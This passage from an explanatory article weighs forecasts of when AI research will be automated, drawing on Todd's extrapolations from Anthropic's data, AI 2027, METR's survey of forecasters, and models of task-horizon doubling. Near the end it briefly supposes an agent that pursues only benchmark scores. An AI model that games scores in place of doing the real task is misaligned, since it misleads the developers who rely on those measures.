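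Benjamin Todd's forecast dates have moved closer. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* forecast something like human-level general AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if trends continued, and in one to two if they accelerated. Todd doubted that the use of AI in research had caused the recent jump in capability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI made researchers' labour about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd converted into progress about 1.2 times as fast. By November, Mowshowitz was quoting a new extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

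Forecasts from these trends depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude carries out with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve through them reaches 95% in early 2027. The curve could also flatten well below those levels if the remaining tasks are the hardest.

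In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research takes off during 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts. In the spring of 2026, Todd reported that takeoff was about two years away, in 2028, under the group's default model with the median assumptions of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. These dates are goals, so they are better evidence of its plans than of what is likely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that such a researcher was "a few years away".

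Sceptics tend to give reasons for delay instead of dates, but Naam's figures can be used to calculate a date. He estimates that agents inside OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. A month of work, or 160 hours, is 600 times as long, which is a little over nine doublings. If task length doubled every four months, agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks around the end of 2029. But the rough fit to OpenAI's own data in the previous section implies a doubling time of nearly two years at that success rate, which would put the date in the 2040s.

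### How earlier forecasts have fared

The accuracy of *AI 2027* so far depends on which of its predictions one checks. Mowshowitz writes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of tasks agents can handle in real work by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because a company can speed up with agents that still need a lot of supervision.

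In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting generally, how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple. Progress was measured by effective compute, the amount of computing that older methods would need to match a newer model. To count as a tripling, effective compute had to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

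The forecasters also considered a world in which AI did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters then raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI succeeding at day-long tasks, because many forecasters already expected it.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026 can't settle the question, because it uses a different index and starting period and covers only one company. Still, a doubling within 14 months of the survey makes 8% look low. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central figures imply about 1.7, although the low end of its range, about 1.2, would fit his forecast.

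Some forecasts of ability on long tasks were too high. Clark reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it was not unreasonable to expect 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Todd's later estimate for the strongest available models was 30 to 40 hours, and METR's older tasks can't measure anything that long. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, and whether that meets the company's goal of a research intern depends on what one expects of an intern.

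In mathematics, by contrast, forecasters underestimated progress. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, they expected a proof in about 2035. These are only a few cases, but forecasters most underestimated progress on work that a program can check completely and most overestimated reliability on ordinary research tasks.

### Forecasts that need more than checkable work

Most forecasts that give early dates take a trend from tasks with an automatic score and extend it, in different ways, to research that has no such score.

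| Forecast | Main evidence | What it assumes about judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Clark: successor built without people by the end of 2028 | Benchmarks of coding and AI engineering | Research seldom needs radical new ideas |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues: projects lasting months automated by mid-2028 | METR's time horizons | Long research projects behave like longer software tasks |
| Todd: near-full automation by the end of 2027 | Anthropic's data on its own research | The last tasks are as easy to hand over as the first |

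Todd's forecast depends least on automatic scoring. Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated. These ratings cover work that no program can score, but they are the company's own, and it has published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings.

Todd mentions a common argument for expecting horizons to grow ever faster, which is that once a model has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks, it should need few new skills for tasks that take several months. One reader answered that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't automatically direct a large project for years.

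Tadepalli's model requires both efficient software and AI that takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli measures the pace of this automation with METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Under the model's central assumptions, automation would be fast enough even if horizons doubled only every 15 months.

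Agents' abilities on OpenAI's own research tasks are growing fast enough to meet that threshold at one success rate but not at another. At 50% success, the rough fit gives a doubling about every five months, which is easily fast enough. At 80%, the doubling time is nearly two years, which is too slow. Tadepalli treats the choice of success rate as unimportant because earlier benchmark horizons doubled equally fast at both. If the difference on OpenAI's tasks is real, software efficiency may not be the main constraint after all.

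The loop could also become self-sustaining only for some abilities. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI gets better at improving algorithms, and the improved algorithms make it better still at that kind of work, while its broader usefulness grows much more slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. The gains might not stay narrow, however, because an agent that only pursues benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help with work that no benchmark covers.
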